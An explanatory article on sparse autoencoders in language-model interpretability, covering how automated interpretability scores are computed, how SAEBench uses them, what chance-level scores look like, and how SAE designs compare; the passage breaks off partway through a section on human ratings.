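# Automated interpretability scores as a benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders

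## Sparse autoencoders and the scoring of explanations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model to split those activations into parts a person can understand. Each part, called a latent, has its own direction and is active on only some pieces of text. SAEs can have from a few thousand to millions of latents, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have a second language model describe each latent in words. They then test how well the description predicts where the latent is active, and the result is the automated interpretability score. The average score over many latents has become a common way to compare SAEs.

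### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, which each layer rewrites in turn. The list at a given layer is the token's activation vector. Most of the numbers don't stand for one thing, and single neurons tend to activate in several unrelated contexts. The leading hypothesis for why is superposition, in which the model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover the features by looking for a set of directions, more numerous than the dimensions, such that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few of them.

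An SAE does this with an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $h$ is the list of latent activations. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one latent, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. "Dictionary" refers to the full set of directions, and also to the trained SAE as a whole.

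Anthropic's summary of *Towards monosemanticity* describes a layer of 512 neurons split into more than 4,000 latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 9B model. On average, between 30 and 66 latents were active on a token, depending on the layer. This average is called L0 and is the usual measure of sparsity.

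Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent activations. This sum is used in place of L0, the number of active latents, because L0 changes in whole steps and so has no useful gradient for training.

Reducing one term tends to increase the other. With $\lambda = 0$, the SAE can use every latent, and the error is small. With a very large $\lambda$, the loss is lowest when every latent is off, and the decoder then produces the same constant vector for any text. At intermediate values, a latent stays active on a token only where the error it removes outweighs the penalty on its activation. An error figure therefore means little without the corresponding L0, so researchers usually train a series of SAEs at different sparsities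 and plot error against L0.

Much of the work since 2023 has tried to shift that curve, and rankings compare the resulting designs. The ReLU SAE is the design described above. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each token and sets the others to zero, which caps the number of active latents without a penalty term. A BatchTopK SAE applies the same rule across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any activation below it. A Gated SAE computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss so that nested portions of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation vector on their own. The version that Karvonen and colleagues train also uses the BatchTopK rule.

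### Why reconstruction and sparsity do not show meaning

An SAE can score well on both reconstruction and sparsity without helping anyone understand the model. Karvonen and colleagues give the limiting case of a dictionary with infinite width and an L0 of 1. Such an SAE could be a lookup table, with one latent for every activation vector that ever occurs. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly and be as sparse as possible.

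Real dictionaries show a milder version of this problem, called feature absorption. Suppose one latent stands for mammals and another for pigs. Both should be active on the word "pig", but training can lower the sparsity penalty by folding the mammal direction into the pig latent and leaving the mammal latent off. Reconstruction is as good as before and L0 is lower, so the dictionary has improved on both standard metrics. But it is harder to interpret, because the mammal latent now means "mammals except pigs".

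Nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, so a sparse autoencoder's latents cannot be checked against one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes reconstruction error and sparsity as proxies, which reflect how the optimisation went rather than whether the latents mean anything. Researchers wanted a score that measured meaning directly and took little enough compute to run on thousands of latents.

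### Where the score came from

The score used for sparse autoencoders came from work on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (May 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write an explanation for each neuron of the older and much smaller GPT-2, and then to predict the neuron's activations from that explanation. OpenAI's post of the same title reports that, of 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000 had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. This was discouraging for anyone who hoped to understand a model neuron by neuron, but the procedure works for any unit that has an activation on each token.

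SAE researchers adopted automated interpretability scoring within months of its introduction. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues used it to compare 150 latents from their SAE at each layer of a small model with 150 directions from each of several alternatives, including random directions, the model's own coordinates, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The SAE latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they hardly improved on the alternatives. In October, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported a large number of interpretable latents from a one-layer model and also scored explanations by having a language model predict activations.

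Both groups used a form of the test that takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues later built an open-source pipeline with forms that take less, and ran it on millions of latents. Their procedure is the easiest to follow in detail.

### One latent, step by step

Researchers first run a large body of text through the language model and the SAE and record a latent's activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. In an invented example, latent 4,711 has an activation of zero on nearly every token, but a positive activation on "shore" in "reeds grew along the shore" and on "bank" in "the boys fished from the bank".

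Next, researchers give some of the activating passages to a language model, called the explainer. Paulo and colleagues give it 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed underneath. For latent 4,711, the explainer writes "words for the edge of a body of water".

The researchers then give the description to a language model called the scorer, along with passages that the explainer did not have. The scorer can be the same model as the explainer, in a separate call. It predicts the activations on these passages from the description alone, and the researchers compare its predictions with the recorded values.

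The choice of fresh passages affects what the score measures. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that a latent may be active on only about 0.01% of tokens. A purely random sample will then probably contain no activating passages, and without any it cannot test a description. Researchers therefore deliberately include activating passages. Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per latent, and they draw the activating ones evenly from weak, middling and strong activations. Van der Ben and colleagues use the ten passages with the strongest activations and ten random ones where the latent is inactive. The score therefore describes performance on an artificial mixture, in which the latent is active thousands of times more often than in ordinary text.

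Here is a small mixture for latent 4,711, with invented results:

| Passage | Latent active? | Scorer's prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| reeds grew along the shore | yes | yes | yes |
| the boys fished from the bank | yes | yes | yes |
| we dragged the canoe up the beach | yes | yes | yes |
| gulls lined the quay | yes | no | no |
| the ferry was halfway across the lake | no | yes | no |
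| the cheque cleared at the bank | no | no | yes |
| the committee adjourned until March | no | no | yes |
| add two eggs and stir | no | no | yes |

### What the scorer predicts, and what chance would give

The table shows detection, the scoring method in which the scorer labels whole passages. Its simplest score is accuracy, the number of correct labels divided by the number of passages. Six of the eight labels are correct, so latent 4,711 scores 0.75. Labeling each passage by coin flip would score 0.5 on average.

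That 0.5 holds only because half the passages are activating. With 10 activating passages among 100, a scorer that labels everything "no" reaches an accuracy of 0.9 with any description, or none. One way round this is to report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. Write $s^+$ for the scorer's prediction on a randomly chosen activating passage and $s^-$ for its prediction on a non-activating one. Then

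$$\text{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s^+ = s^-)$$

and the chance level is 0.5 whatever the mixture. In the table there are 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. The activating passage has the higher prediction in 9 of them, 6 are ties and 1 is the wrong way round, so the AUC is (9 + 3)/16 = 0.75. This equals the accuracy, and always will when the predictions are plain yes or no and the two groups are the same size. The two measures come apart once the scorer gives graded confidence.

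Detection scores are also coarse. With 20 passages per latent, as in van der Ben and colleagues' setup, changing one label moves the latent's score by 0.05. When Paulo and colleagues scored random descriptions, the median was 0.51 and the middle half of the scores ran from 0.45 to 0.58, so a detection score of 0.57 for one latent is weak evidence that its description is better than a random one.

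Simulation is the older method, the one from Bills and colleagues. The scorer predicts how strongly the latent is active on each token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $\hat{a}_t$ and the real activations $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

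The bars denote averages. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and chance is 0. The scorer can use any scale because correlation doesn't depend on units. GPT-4 described one of the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries as the letter W and words beginning with it, and that explanation scored 0.55. It described another of the five as actions performed by a subject or object, and that explanation scored −0.11.

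Simulation is strict about position. Suppose that in "reeds grew along the shore" the real activation is 8 on "shore" and 0 on the other four words, and the scorer predicts 8 on "reeds" and 0 elsewhere. The correlation over those five words is −0.25. Detection would count the same passage as a success, because the scorer correctly took it to be about the water's edge. (Implementations under the same name can differ here. van der Ben and colleagues define simulation token by token, but the prompt they print asks for one number per text.)

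Simulation is also slow and expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs about 18,700 dollars by token-by-token simulation and 588 dollars by detection. A faster variant of simulation costs 3,600 dollars, but it needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models do not provide. Paulo and colleagues also argue that, because a latent is at zero on almost every token, most of the variation in its activation is between on and off, so a description that predicts when the latent is on accounts for most of that variation. They also had people rate a small sample of 81 descriptions, and detection scores tracked the human ratings about as closely as simulation scores did (rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.60).

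Fuzzing takes about as much compute as detection and restores some of the sensitivity to token position that detection lacks. The scorer receives passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Some passages have marks on the tokens where the latent is active, and others have them elsewhere. For example, "the boys fished from the bank" might have either "bank" or "fished" marked. The score is again accuracy or AUC. Chance is 0.5 for AUC, and also for accuracy when half the passages are marked correctly. Paulo and colleagues' random descriptions also had a median score of 0.51 on fuzzing.

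A description can pass this test with little information about context. If the explainer had written only "nouns for places", a mark on "bank" would still look right and a mark on "fished" would still look wrong. The same description would score poorly in detection, because nouns for places are common in the non-activating passages.

Purity turns the comparison around. It comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a framework that grades descriptions in four ways. The scorer rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the described concept, and the researchers discard the ambiguous 1s. They then sort the remaining passages by the latent's real activation, strongest first, and measure whether the concept passages come out on top. The measure is average precision:

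$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the top $j$ passages that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept passages that the top $j$ contain. In practice this amounts to averaging $p_j$ over the positions where a concept passage sits.

Suppose latent 4,711 is also active on "the brink of bankruptcy", and six passages are ranked by its activation. Three are about the water's edge, and the other three, including the bankruptcy passage, are not. If the bankruptcy passage ranks third and the other two unrelated passages rank last, the water's edge passages are in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92. If the bankruptcy passage ranks first instead, they move to positions 2, 3 and 4, and the average precision falls to (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.64. This is no better than chance, since a random ordering of these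 six passages gives 0.65 on average.

In large samples, the chance level of purity is about equal to the share of passages that express the concept. In small samples it is higher. A purity of 0.6 is therefore well above chance when one passage in ten expresses the concept, but no better than chance when six in ten do. Two purity scores can be compared only if they were computed on comparable mixtures of passages.

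Purity detects descriptions that are true but incomplete. For example, one unit that Puri and colleagues examined has low purity because it reacts strongly to the word "each" and also to many unrelated words. Purity misses some other faults. Another unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described simply as "belt". Its purity was still high, although texts that a language model wrote from the description failed to activate the unit. Puri and colleagues use a separate measure, clarity, to detect this problem.

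Paulo and colleagues also tried two other scoring methods. One compares text embeddings of the description and the passages, and the other measures how much the description helps a language model predict the passages' wording. Comparisons of dictionaries have mostly relied on detection and simulation.

### From the score of a latent to the score of a dictionary

A latent can be meaningful and still score low, since the score reflects the explainer and the scorer as well as the latent. The explainer may have missed the pattern. Cunningham and colleagues note that language models sometimes struggle when a unit's activity depends on the token before or after. Or the pattern may be in how the latent affects the model's output rather than in the text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has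 no simple description, and its detection score is 0.6.

Researchers rank dictionaries by averaging the scores of a sample of latents from each. Every latent normally counts equally in this average, although some are used far more than others. The ten most frequently active latents therefore hardly affect the average, but Zhang and Wang found that in SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, they accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and for over 30% in some dictionaries.

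Averaging also means that the scores of latents can be unreliable when the scores of dictionaries are reliable, and vice versa. If chance moves each latent's score by about 0.1 from one run to the next, independently of the others, the mean of 1,000 latents moves by only about 0.003. The ranking of latents could then be nearly random while the ranking of dictionaries stayed stable. Conversely, a new prompt that raised every score in one dictionary by 0.02 and left a rival's scores unchanged would not affect the ranking of latents within either dictionary, but it would reverse the ranking of the two dictionaries if the first had been 0.01 behind.

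## How SAEBench computes its interpretability score and compares dictionaries

Researchers who propose a new kind of SAE usually compare it with older kinds on SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls it the de facto standard. Karvonen and colleagues released a beta version in December 2024 and a revised one in March 2025. The version they published at a conference later in 2025 has eight metrics and covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs: the ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka SAEs described above, and P-anneal, a ReLU SAE whose sparsity penalty changes form during training.

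Automated interpretability, one of the eight metrics, is a version of detection. It uses a different mixture of passages from Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, and guessing would give a different score.

### From 2 million tokens to one number

The evaluation first runs 2 million tokens from The Pile, a large and varied text collection, through the language model and the SAE in sequences of 128 tokens and records the activations. It skips start-of-text, end-of-text and padding markers because some SAEs' training data lacks them. It then picks 1,000 latents at random, excluding dead ones, which are never active. The sample is the same size at every width, so it covers about a quarter of a dictionary with 4,000 latents but 1.5% of one with 65,000.

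The code skips dead latents, so the score does not penalise a dictionary for having them. A dictionary with 60% dead latents can score as well as one with none if its live latents are equally easy to describe. Dead latents can distort other metrics too. In the beta version, ReLU SAEs had low feature absorption, but they had the highest of all the designs after Karvonen and colleagues improved how they trained them. They now think the earlier result came from a high percentage of dead latents.

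For each latent, the code collects passages of 21 tokens. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) scored 90 of their own SAEs with SAEBench and list 12 passages around the strongest activations, 7 "importance-weighted" passages and 10 random ones. The code draws an importance-weighted passage with a probability proportional to its activation. If a latent has an activation of 10 in ten passages and an activation of 1 in ninety others, the strong passages are a tenth of the total, but the first draw has a 53% chance (100/190) of picking one. Weak activations can therefore enter the test, but less often than they occur in the text.

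The explainer writes a description from 15 passages, 10 of the strongest and 5 of the importance-weighted ones. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens, which are those whose activation exceeds 1% of the latent's maximum.

The scorer receives the description and the other 14 passages, in random order and without marks. It replies once for the whole set, with either the numbers of the passages where it predicts the latent is active or the word "None". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, both writes the description and acts as the scorer.

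Some latents activate too rarely for this procedure, which needs 19 activating passages. A sample of 2 million tokens contains that many different passages only if the latent is active on at least about one token in 100,000. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which applies the protocol to latents that stop activating when an adjective is added to a noun, discards any latent that has no activations left once its strongest passages are set aside. It starts with more than 100 latents per group so that 100 remain. Such filtering removes the rarest latents from the sample, and at a given L0 a wide dictionary has more of these than a narrow one.

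A latent's score is the fraction of the 14 passages for which the prediction matches the latent's real state. Wang and colleagues describe this as the average precision of the predictions, but their formula computes accuracy, which is a different metric from the average precision used for purity. The dictionary's score is the unweighted mean of the sampled latents' scores.

Scoring a dictionary with 16,000 latents takes about nine minutes on one consumer graphics card. According to SAEBench's documentation, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the default settings are in a configuration file that anyone can edit. Two papers can therefore report "SAEBench" interpretability scores that come from different tests.

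### What a guesser would score

Karvonen and colleagues describe in their appendix a scoring set of ten random passages, two with the strongest activations and two importance-weighted ones, which matches the counts in Wang and colleagues. The ten random passages are usually inactive, and the other four are active. A scorer that always answers "None", whatever the description, therefore usually gets ten of the fourteen right, for a score of 0.714.

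No other way of guessing does as well. Coin flips give 0.5. A scorer that somehow knew the mixture and marked four passages at random would average 0.59. So 0.714 is the natural zero point, and a published score $s$ is easier to read as a fraction of the distance from there to a perfect score:

$$s' = \frac{s - 10/14}{1 - 10/14} = 3.5\,s - 2.5$$

Counting errors gives the same figure. Answering "None" produces four errors per latent. A dictionary with a score of 0.839 averages 2.25 errors per latent, so its descriptions remove 44% of the original four errors, and $s'$ is 0.44.

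Chanin ran the evaluation five times on each of four publicly available SAEs. The rescaled values and error counts below are calculated from the averages of those runs.

| SAE | Published scale | Errors per 14 passages | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents | 0.820 | 2.5 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 latents | 0.839 | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 latents | 0.860 | 2.0 | 0.51 |
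| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.868 | 1.8 | 0.54 |

(These SAEs come from three different language models, so the table is not a ranking.)

The four published scores all look high and lie within 0.048 of one another. Only the top 0.286 of the scale lies above guessing, so the largest gap between the scores is 17% of that range. Rescaling the scores to this range multiplies both the differences between dictionaries and the random error by 3.5, so it doesn't make the differences more reliable or change the dictionaries' order. It does change how good the descriptions look. At a score of 0.84, a scorer with the descriptions still makes more than half as many errors as one that ignores them, although 0.84 sounds close to perfect.

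One of Chanin's control SAEs fits this reading. Chanin replaced the weights of the 16,000-latent Gemma SAE with random ones, set the threshold to keep L0 the same, and scored a smaller sample of 200 latents. The random SAE scored 0.694, while the original scored 0.790 under the same reduced settings. Answering "None" every time would score slightly higher than the random SAE on a set with exactly ten inactive passages.

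A random passage may happen to contain an activation, and Karvonen and colleagues do not say how they label it if so. If the label follows the real activation, as the formula in Wang and colleagues implies, the guessing score falls below 0.714. If every random passage counts as inactive, the guessing score stays at 0.714, but a scorer that correctly recognises the activation is marked wrong.

This matters least for wide, sparse dictionaries, so the rescaled figures are most reliable there. With 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80, the average latent is active on about 0.12% of tokens. On average, it will be active in at most about 0.25 passages out of the ten random ones, which hardly changes the floor. With 16,000 latents and an L0 of 125, as in Chanin's control test, it could be active in up to 1.6 passages, which would put the floor between 0.60 and 0.714. With 4,000 latents and an L0 of 640,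 the average latent is active on about 16% of tokens, and 0.714 may be a poor estimate of the floor.

A different mixture of passages would change the floor far more. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports SAEBench interpretability scores, with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as explainer and scorer. According to its appendix, the prompts follow the SAEBench defaults, but it lists two passages with the strongest activations, ten importance-weighted ones and two random ones. The appendix may have swapped two of the counts. If the counts are correct, twelve of the fourteen passages are active, and a score of 0.84 is worse than the 0.857 a scorer would get by marking every passage as active.

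### What the fourteen passages can miss

Accuracy can also give the same score to a description that is too narrow and one that is too broad. Suppose that with the narrow description, the scorer finds only two of the four active passages but raises no false alarms, while with the broad one it finds all four but also marks two random passages. Both descriptions score 12/14, or 0.857. Averaging the accuracy on active passages with the accuracy on inactive passages would give the narrow description 0.75 and the broad one 0.9.

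In practice, broad descriptions also lose few points because the counterexamples are sampled at random. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, and that the test gets weaker as SAEs get larger and latents more specific. For example, "outdoor scenery" is much too broad a description of the invented latent 4,711 from earlier, which is active on words for the edge of a body of water. But few of ten random passages from The Pile will be about outdoor scenery, so the scorer will rarely mark one by mistake, and the score will hardly drop.

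The test misses feature absorption in the same way. The latent that means "mammals except pigs" will probably get the description "mammals". Its four active passages will be about other mammals, and the ten random passages are unlikely to include one about pigs. The latent can therefore score 1.0 even though its description omits the exception that makes the latent hard to use. An interpretability score alone can't distinguish a dictionary with much absorption from one with little, which is a good reason to use other metrics alongside it.

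### The other seven metrics

Loss recovered measures reconstruction by its effect on the language model. The researchers replace the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction while the model runs, and record how well the model still predicts the next token. With $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ for the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ for the loss when zeros replace the activation vector, the score is

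$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

If the three losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 11.0, the score is 7.8/8.0, or 0.975. This scale is also compressed at the top, because replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction gets a high score.

Sparse probing tests whether a human-labelled concept has its own latent. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as telling one profession from others in short biographies. For each task, they average every latent's activation over each text and find the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. They then train a simple classifier on only those latents, using 4,000 texts, and test it on another 1,000. The main results use $k = 1$. After publication, the maintainers added a variant called sae-probes, with 113 datasets and more careful fitting of the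 classifier, so SAE Bench lists nine items under a heading that gives the number as eight.

The feature absorption metric uses first letters, because it is easy to know whether a word starts with S. A classifier trained on the model's own activations supplies a direction for "starts with S", and sparse probing picks out the SAE's main latent (or latents) for the same property. On some words the main latent contributes less along that direction than the activation vector contains, and other latents make up the difference. The absorption score for such a word is the other latents' share of what the SAE contributes:

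$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{others}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{others}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction, and $p$ the classifier's direction. If the main latent contributes 1 on the word "short" and a latent for that word contributes 3, the absorption score is 0.75. When the main latent is sufficient, the score is 0. Karvonen and colleagues average over words and report one minus the result, so higher is better.

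Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. The researchers train it to separate professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier relies partly on gender. They then set to zero the few latents most associated with gender and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is the share of the possible improvement:

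$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

If accuracy on the balanced data is 60% for the biased classifier, 74% for the repaired one, and 95% for a properly trained one, the score is (74 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.4. Researchers choose how many latents to set to zero. Karvonen and colleagues try values from 5 to 500 and focus on 20, while Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting.

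Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes and needs no biased data. The researchers train a classifier for each class, zero the latents most relevant to one class, and measure how much each classifier's accuracy falls. The score is the fall for the intended class minus the average fall for the others. If accuracy drops by 0.20 for dentists and by 0.02 for the other professions, the score is 0.18.

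RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) applies a similar test to facts. The researchers use a trained mask to select which latent activations to copy from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris", then put the result back into the language model. If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it avoids unintended ones.

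Unlearning is the only metric based on knowledge somebody might want to remove. The researchers find latents that activate on biology text but rarely on Wikipedia text, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. They then count how many multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology the model still answers correctly. Among the settings that keep the model's accuracy on unrelated questions above 99%, they choose the one with the fewest correct answers about hazardous biology.

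### Encoder, decoder or both

Some of these metrics depend only on the encoder, which decides when each latent is active, and not on the decoder, which holds the latents' directions. Chanin separated the two by shuffling the decoder of the 16,000-latent Gemma SAE, so that every latent kept its activations but received the direction of some other latent. As a reconstruction of the model's activations, the result is useless. These are the averages of three runs on reduced settings:

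| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |

Automated interpretability and both kinds of sparse probing use only the encoder. SCR and RAVEL scores fall sharply without the right decoder. TPP scores do too, but that result is less certain in these figures because the original SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 across runs. The test did not include the other three metrics, but by definition they also depend on the decoder. Loss recovered needs a reconstruction, the absorption formula contains decoder directions, and unlearning changes latents to change what the decoder writes back into the model.

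A high interpretability score therefore means that people can say when the latents are active. It doesn't measure how the language model's behavior changes when someone turns a latent up or down. Two designs with identical encoders but decoders of very different quality would get the same interpretability score, apart from noise.

### How scores become a ranking

Every ranking in SAEBench uses a single metric, because Karvonen and colleagues do not add the eight metrics into a total. The metrics differ in scale and noise, and users want different things from SAEs, so any set of weights would be arbitrary.

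SAEBench also ranks SAE designs under matched conditions. The suite contains SAEs with 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, trained on one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia-160M. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. For each design and width, the researchers targeted six values of L0: 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They plot each metric against L0, with one curve per design. Karvonen and colleagues warn that comparing their SAEs with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs is not like-for-like, because the training data and the length of training differ.

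Matching L0 is harder than matching width. Researchers can set the L0 of a TopK SAE directly, but with a sparsity penalty they have to adjust the penalty by trial and error to reach the L0 they want. Many of the metrics correlate strongly with L0, so a small mismatch can decide a comparison. The advice in the paper and the package is therefore to train several SAEs with L0s between 20 and 200, along with directly comparable baselines, rather than rely on a single pair.

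In this invented example, designs A and B have the same width and come from the same layer. The table gives their interpretability scores.

| L0 | Design A | Design B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.880 | 0.850 | A |
| 40 | 0.860 | 0.845 | A |
| 80 | 0.830 | 0.835 | B |
| 160 | 0.790 | 0.820 | B |

The curves cross at an L0 of about 67, so the result of testing a single pair depends on its L0. A is more interpretable in a pair tested at 40 but less interpretable in a pair tested at 160.

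Suppose now that A has a sparsity penalty and B is a TopK SAE, and the researchers want to compare them at an L0 of 80. B's L0 is exactly 80, but A's comes out at 60, where A's curve gives a score of about 0.842. A appears to beat B, which scores 0.835, but only because A is sparser than intended. At an L0 of 80, A would score lower than B.

Averaging over a range doesn't settle the ranking either, because the result depends on the range. Over all four rows, A leads with a mean of 0.840 to B's 0.8375. Without the row for 20, B leads with 0.833 to A's 0.827. Karvonen and colleagues use such averages, over L0 values from 40 to 200, to show how metrics change with dictionary width. They caution that the averages are mainly for following that trend and not for comparing designs, since the designs' actual L0 values are spread differently over the range. The ranking is clear if one curve lies above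 the other throughout the range that matters, but if the curves cross, it depends on which L0 someone intends to use.

### What equal weights leave out

Each point on such a curve is an unweighted mean, so it can hide low interpretability in the latents that users would encounter most often. Karvonen and colleagues note that latents that activate very frequently tend to be less interpretable, and SAEBench reports the percentage of such latents separately.

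For example, suppose 1% of a dictionary's latents are active very often and score 0.65, while the other 99% score 0.85. The mean score is 0.848. But if the frequent latents make up 30% of all activations, weighting each latent by how often it activates gives a mean of only 0.79 (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.85). A second dictionary whose latents all score 0.84 has a lower unweighted mean, but more of the latents active on an ordinary sentence will be well described. The right weighting depends on the use. Counting latents equally makes sense for finding one rare concept in a dictionary, while weighting them by activation makes more sense for explaining what the model is doing on a given text.

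If a wide dictionary splits one feature into several narrow latents (feature splitting), the mean also counts each latent separately, so each one with a simple description adds another high score. A feature that the dictionary failed to learn has no latent, so it cannot lower the score.

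## What published comparisons of dictionaries have found

SAEs clearly score higher on interpretability than cruder ways of splitting up activations, but the scores have seldom distinguished one recent SAE design from another. Karvonen and colleagues found that Google's Gemma Scope SAEs scored much higher than single neurons, principal components and the raw coordinates of the activation vector. Among the seven designs they trained, they name the best and worst on most metrics but not on interpretability. They also cite earlier work with a similar result. In August 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team found that most designs performed about equally well, though better than the standard ReLU SAE.

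### SAEBench's results by design

Karvonen and colleagues plot each design's interpretability score against L0 at each width and put the individual results in an online browser. In the paper, they don't print the values or say how far apart the designs are. They report that the score generally rises with width in every design, from 4,000 latents to 65,000, and is often higher at low L0. In Gemma Scope, the rise with width continues up to a million latents.

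In Chanin's repeated runs, the Gemma SAE with 65,000 latents scored only 0.019 higher than the one with 16,000, a difference of about a quarter of an error per 14 passages. The two SAEs may differ in L0 as well as width.

Wider dictionaries may score higher on interpretability partly because broad descriptions pass the test more easily in them. Feature absorption, SCR and TPP scores get worse as the Gemma Scope dictionaries get wider, so someone choosing a width by those three metrics would take a small dictionary rather than the largest, which has the best interpretability score.

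Several other metrics separate the designs much more clearly. The table gives the results that Karvonen and colleagues describe for SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, mostly at L0 values between 40 and 200.

| Metric | Matryoshka SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | behind TopK and BatchTopK | last |
| Feature absorption | first | last |
| SCR | first | last |
| TPP | first | last |
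| RAVEL | first | last |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | first or nearly first | first overall, at L0 above 200 |
| Unlearning | no lead reported | about level with the rest |
| Automated interpretability | no lead reported | no deficit reported |

(The entry for sparse probing is vague because the conference paper counts it among the five metrics that Matryoshka SAEs lead, while Karvonen and colleagues wrote in their March 2025 release notes that these SAEs were only near the best. All the scores on that metric fall in a narrow range.)

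Matryoshka SAEs lead on SCR and absorption by 30 to 40%, but they rank fifth of seven on reconstruction at L0 values below 100. BatchTopK reconstructs best in that range, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. At L0 values between 100 and 500, most of the designs reconstruct about equally well, but P-anneal and ReLU still do worse.

The Matryoshka lead is clearest at 65,000 latents and may shrink or vanish in narrower dictionaries. It also often disappears above an L0 of 200. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, there is no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a model of that size represents concepts such as professions, which the test relies on, only weakly.

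One likely reason the Matryoshka design's lead does not carry over to the interpretability score is that the design reduces absorption, which the interpretability test mostly misses. The other five designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal) were mainly attempts to improve reconstruction, and Karvonen and colleagues found them hard to tell apart on many of the metrics.

### Ratings by people and by Gemini in 2024

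The papers that introduced these designs also found a near-tie on interpretability. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) showed in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that Gated SAEs reconstruct activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same L0. To test whether the latents were also easier to interpret, they had five raters judge 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven judge 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters did not know which SAE a latent came from. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no", counted as 2, 1 and 0.

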